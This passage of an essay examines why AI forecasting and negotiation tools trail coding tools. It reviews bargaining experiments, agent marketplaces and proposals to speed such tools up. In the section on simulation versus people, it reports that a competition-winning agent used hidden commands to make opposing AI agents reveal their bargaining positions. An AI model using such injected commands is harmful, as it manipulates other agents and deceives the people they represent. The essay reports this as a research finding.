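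Better evidence will come slowly. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of the Metaculus community and, for some events, political experts. Readers can sort the forecasts by time horizon, which will eventually show how accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens.

Forecasts about AI itself have done badly even over short periods. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. In November, Claude helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A single miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since about one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. But Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every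 year. Some experts doubt that this problem is specific to AI.

AI companies have a strong reason to want good forecasts of AI progress, because they commit billions of dollars to computing power years in advance. Google DeepMind and xAI both have systems near the top of ForecastBench, so at least two of these companies are working on forecasting. If their staff start to plan with these tools, the own-use explanation predicts that forecasts about AI, which currently seem to be worse than forecasts about elections, will improve faster.

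## What each explanation predicts for negotiation tools

Negotiation is even harder to check than forecasting. People can eventually compare a forecast with what happened, but two negotiators have no such way to find out whether they missed a better agreement. Simulations are an exception because researchers decide what each side wants, so they can check whether a better agreement was possible.

The difficulty also depends on the kind of tool. A bargaining agent works for one side, for example by getting a shop a lower price from its supplier. A mediator works with all the parties, asks what they need and drafts compromises. A search tool collects everyone's preferences and looks for terms they would all accept. Ten issues with four options each allow more than a million agreements, which is far too many for people to compare but which a computer can compare easily.

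### How two sides miss a better deal

Suppose companies A and B are closing a joint business and have to divide a warehouse and a fleet of vans. A values the warehouse at 8 points and the vans at 2, while B values them at 3 and 7. Each company values half of an asset at half its points.

| Deal | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both evenly | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A takes the warehouse, B takes the vans | 8 | 7 | 15 |
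| A takes the warehouse and two-sevenths of the vans | 8.6 | 5 | 13.6 |

Both companies do much better if each takes what it wants most than if they split everything evenly. A mediator or search tool should find that deal. An agent that bargains only for company A should instead push for a deal that leaves company B no better off than an even split, even though this lowers the combined total. Developers therefore need a different score for each kind of tool.

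A program that knows all four values can score any of these deals instantly, and a model could practise against it millions of times. In real talks, A and B keep their values private, for good reason. Suppose a search tool asks both sides for their values and picks the best deal that gives them equal points. If both are honest, each gets about 7.3 points. If A falsely claims to value the warehouse at 6 and the vans at 4, A actually gets about 8.2 and B about 6.4. B will also adapt once it suspects a trick, so a tactic that worked last month may fail today. And if the talks end in an even split, both companies may be satisfied without knowing that they missed a better deal.

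Better negotiators can't entirely solve this. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller whose limits are private, if both can walk away and nobody subsidises the deal (cited in Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*).

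### Which tools should improve first?

If AI leads in coding mainly because code is easy to check, it should improve fastest at simulated bargaining over prices, where a program knows both sides' limits and can score each deal. It should improve much more slowly at diplomacy. If a ceasefire collapses after three years, nobody can rerun the talks to find out whether other terms would have lasted.

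The revenue explanation predicts early progress in procurement and shopping. In 2022, Walmart began using Pactum's automated negotiator to renegotiate contracts with suppliers too small to justify a human negotiator's time. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that such automation multiplies an agent's systematic errors as well as its gains. Meta's tools help Facebook Marketplace sellers answer enquiries and draft offers. Google has worked with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, to develop a payment system for AI agents. Revenue should also favour bargaining agents over mediators, because a company that saves money on supplies has an obvious reason to pay for the tool, while the benefits of a good compromise are spread among everyone involved.

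The data explanation predicts slow progress on serious negotiations. Governments publish treaties, but usually not the instructions they gave their negotiators or the offers they rejected. Haggling over consumer goods is an exception. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million negotiations on eBay, and another in which agents trained on past eBay transactions outperformed human buyers by making lower opening offers and bargaining longer.

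If AI is ahead in coding because developers use their own tools, we should expect little progress in negotiation tools for now. AI companies negotiate over chips, data licences and salaries, but people apparently still do the negotiating. Their engineers therefore don't run into a negotiation agent's failures every day, as they do with a coding agent's.

### Two early successes with people

The best-known early negotiating system is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make private alliances and often break them. One part of Cicero planned moves, and a language model wrote messages to support those plans. In 40 anonymous online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

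The game Diplomacy lacks the main difficulties of real diplomacy. Every player wants the same thing, control of the board, and the final position shows exactly who succeeded. Meta could also train Cicero on the private messages from about 40,000 earlier games. Cicero's success therefore fits both the verification and data explanations, and gives little reason to favor one over the other.

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind described in 2024, is an AI mediator. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their views on a political question. One model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The group then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. More than 5,000 people took part, and they preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

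No program could score these statements exactly, so the system learned from people's ratings. That counts against a strict version of the verification explanation. But the ratings took minutes to collect, and participants only had to endorse a statement without giving anything up. Negotiators who have to cut a budget or surrender territory can't judge a compromise as quickly.

### Training negotiators on exact scores

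Developers began applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to bargaining in earnest in 2026. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy products from another copy of the same model. When the two agreed on a price, the buyer's reward was:

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

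If the buyer has $50, the seller's cost is $30 and they settle on $35, the reward is 0.75. Walking away scores 0, and offering more than the budget scores −1. A real buyer would know that it had saved $15 but not that it could have saved $20, so this reward can be calculated only when someone knows the seller's cost.

The buyer trained on 802 products with real Amazon prices. It first learned to open with very low offers. When these became so low that sellers kept walking away, it learned to concede a little. Later its opening offers fell again, but by then it was better at keeping the seller talking, and it still reached a deal about 90% of the time. On 128 new products, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.40 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much more capable general model, and 0.01 for the Qwen model before training.

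The same group trained a seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The seller had seven messages to divide among three buyers with hidden budgets. It scored 0.58, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.1, and made almost all of its deals with the buyer who had the largest budget. GPT-5.1 contacted nearly every buyer but made only 38% of its deals with the richest.

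In the seller's training, however, one of the three buyers always had a budget of at least the list price. A seller that had learned this could safely hold out for nearly the full price, while GPT-5.1 presumably had no reason to expect such a buyer. When the researchers used five buyers with more varied budgets, the trained seller scored 0.54 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.40. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to opening offers, which now gave away more about the buyers' budgets, but it could also have shrunk because what the seller had learned about the original three buyers was less useful.

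The trained seller also closed fewer deals in this second test, 71% compared with 95% for GPT-5.1. It held out for better prices and lost some sales that would have benefited both sides. This was worth it for the seller, but a mediator that behaved the same way would be failing at its job.

#### When the reward is wrong

Training a model with a program that has access to both sides' limits can still produce the wrong behavior. Bergemann and colleagues first trained small Qwen models to imitate negotiations by a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. After imitation training, the models held out for better terms. One buyer's share of the available gain rose from 22% to 41%, while one seller's deal rate fell from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes, lowering the buyer's share to 20% and raising the seller's deal rate to 99%.

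Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. It gave zero points for the outcome both when a model walked away and when it accepted a loss, so the model had little reason to refuse a bad deal. The smaller of their two seller models became more willing to sell at a loss. When no profitable deal was possible, it still made a deal in 6.5% of negotiations with OpenAI's o3-mini, up from 4% before any training. Liu and colleagues got better results, probably in part because they penalized the model for breaking the budget, although they also used a larger model. So far, the experiments support the verification explanation, provided the score reflects what the user wants.

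### Agents that trade for people

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude buy and sell belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell. Agents then negotiated on the company's Slack without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one they already had.

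Anthropic also ran three versions of the market whose deals didn't count. In two of them, a random half of the participants had Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the fairest score. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

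This is a problem for the own-use explanation. An engineer notices when a coding agent breaks a program, but these employees didn't notice that their agents had got them worse prices. Anthropic found the difference only by running the same market several times. If AI companies used bargaining agents every day, their staff would report strange messages and unwanted snowboards, but they would probably miss the most expensive mistakes.

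*Project Deal* also shows that general ability helps in bargaining. Choosing a better model had a statistically significant effect on prices, while telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no such effect after Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

#### Larger markets

Finding someone to trade with can be harder than agreeing on terms. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. An order counted as a success only if it met all of the customer's requirements, such as a particular meal at a restaurant with live music.

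When a perfect search gave each agent the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest possible benefit for customers. They did worse with ordinary search, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from three results to 100 lowered the benefit by 4% for GPT-4o and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a business could win customers by replying quickly instead of offering better food. This gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones.

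These models are now old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. But Microsoft could measure the mistakes only because it had invented all the customers and knew exactly what each one wanted.

### Do gains in simulation carry over to people?

Some tactics that work on machines would fail with people. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 entrants from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a bargaining agent. The agents all ran on the same small OpenAI model and held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The agent that won the most value used hidden commands to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. A person would just have found the messages odd. The agent also ranked in the bottom 4% on its opponents' ratings of how it treated them.

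Other results resembled findings about human negotiators. Friendly agents reached more deals, while forceful ones gained more from the deals they made. The best all-round agent worked out its own priorities and its opponent's likely ones before saying anything. It reached deals in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for creating value, claiming it and leaving a good impression.

People also took part in 1,550 negotiations with these agents. Human and AI ratings of the experience had a correlation of 0.54, so one predicts about 29% of the variation in the other. AI ratings are therefore useful for testing whether an agent is pleasant to deal with, but they don't show that it would get equally good prices when negotiating with people.

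People also bargain differently from models. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a comparison in which groups of humans and groups of language models achieved similar total gains. The models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. An AI buyer that has practised only against accommodating models may be unprepared for someone who refuses five offers in a row.

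Liu and colleagues tested their trained buyer against several unfamiliar AI sellers, and the training carried over, though with smaller gains. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the buyer's score fell from 0.77 to 0.41, still more than twice what GPT-5.4 scored as a buyer against the same seller. Against a seller told to refuse almost everything, the trained buyer scored 0.12 and GPT-5.4 scored about zero.

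Competition can cause a sharper drop. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports that an agent trained in one-on-one talks made far fewer deals once rival agents competed for the same customers. Another version, trained alongside rivals, avoided that problem but failed because the information it received in use didn't match what it had seen in training.

Business schools already give students negotiating roles with assigned values, which is a good way to test agents against people. In *PieArena* (2026), students negotiated against an AI this way and reached deals in about 92% of sessions. The deal rate doesn't show whether they missed better terms, but researchers can calculate that from the assigned values. They could also test whether training in simulation helps agents negotiate with people by randomly assigning students to face either a trained agent or a general model. Neither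 Liu and colleagues nor Bergemann and colleagues tested their trained agents on people.

For diplomacy, even a good result with students would be weak evidence. *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark for trade negotiations between AI agents, warns that its simplified world is not a guide to real policy. A minister facing an election next month may reject a deal that would score very well in any simulation.

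### The case for speeding up these tools deliberately

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, wants people to build forecasting and negotiation tools sooner than the market would. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that such tools could help companies and countries agree to develop AI more cautiously instead of racing. Because AI is advancing quickly, having a tool a few months earlier could mean having it before a dangerous new ability appears.

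Its proposals cover most of what a tool needs. Developers could collect specialised data, build benchmarks for negotiation, and write software that helps existing models do the job. Supporters could persuade AI companies and governments to reserve computing power for this work, and prepare institutions to adopt the results. These steps don't require everyone's consent, whereas slowing down a dangerous technology often does.

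Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* describes negotiation tools as most promising where there are many issues to settle and good compromises are hard to find by hand. It also proposes AI intermediaries that could check sensitive information without passing it on. For example, two governments could use one to confirm that both were complying with an arms agreement without revealing where their weapons are. The paper suggests that many of these tools could run on existing models.

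Forethought acknowledges that better coordination isn't always good. The same tools could help a small group take power, and tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible. A search tool that finds the best deal for everyone in a negotiation might find one that harms people outside it.

#### Matching the measure to the cause

If verification is the main obstacle, funders should pay for better ways to score negotiations. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) makes a start with simulated opponents whose preferences are hidden. The agent has to estimate those preferences as well as make offers, so researchers can tell a bad guess from a bad tactic. For real talks, both sides could privately tell a neutral program, after signing, what each term was really worth to them. Companies A and B would then learn that by splitting evenly they had missed a deal worth 8 to A and 7 to B. Some negotiators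 would refuse or lie, especially if they expected to meet again, but even a few hundred honest cases would show how often people miss better deals.

If data is the obstacle, funders should collect records of negotiations. Retired diplomats could re-enact old negotiations, and companies could share finished ones after removing confidential details. The records need to include what each side privately wanted, because a model can learn how negotiators talk from transcripts alone, but not who did well. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* recommends starting this kind of work now, because faster AI can't shorten the time it takes to record people.

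If revenue is the obstacle, a government or foundation could promise to buy a mediation tool that meets an agreed standard. This would help most where no single customer has enough reason to pay for one. However, it is hard to know how large the promise should be, because studies of drug research differ about twentyfold on how strongly companies respond to larger markets. The buyer would also need a verifier to tell whether a tool met the standard.

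If developers' own use matters most, AI companies should use these tools in their own negotiations, first for office purchases and perhaps later in talks with rivals about safety. They would also have to compare several agents on the same task, as Anthropic did, instead of relying on staff to notice bad terms.

The verifier looks like the best place to start, because training, purchase guarantees and useful staff feedback all require a way to recognise a good deal. For diplomacy, records may matter as much, since a simulation built without them could reward tactics that no real government would accept.

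### Would general progress deliver them anyway?

The main objection to these measures is that better general models will soon make them unnecessary. In forecasting, everything the specialists add is worth only about six to nine months of progress. *Project Deal* suggests something similar for bargaining, since switching to a better model was enough to improve the terms. Forethought itself doubts that anyone could bring an important tool forward by decades, and thinks the gain might be only weeks or months for tools that companies badly want.

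Specialised training had a large effect in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where it helped a fairly small model score nearly twice as high as GPT-5.4. But they didn't test the much stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic released later in 2026, which may have closed much of the gap. The objection is strongest for shopping and procurement, where companies will pay for good agents without a foundation's help.

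The case for waiting for better models is weaker for mediation between governments. A six-month head start matters more than it sounds if other abilities develop as fast as programming, where AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete) would roughly triple in that time. Even an excellent mediator is useless if nobody will confide in it. A government won't tell an AI model the least it would accept if it fears that the company running the model, or that company's own government, could read the conversation. Making the model smarter won't remove that fear, so someone still has to build systems that both sides can inspect, and test them in small negotiations before a crisis.
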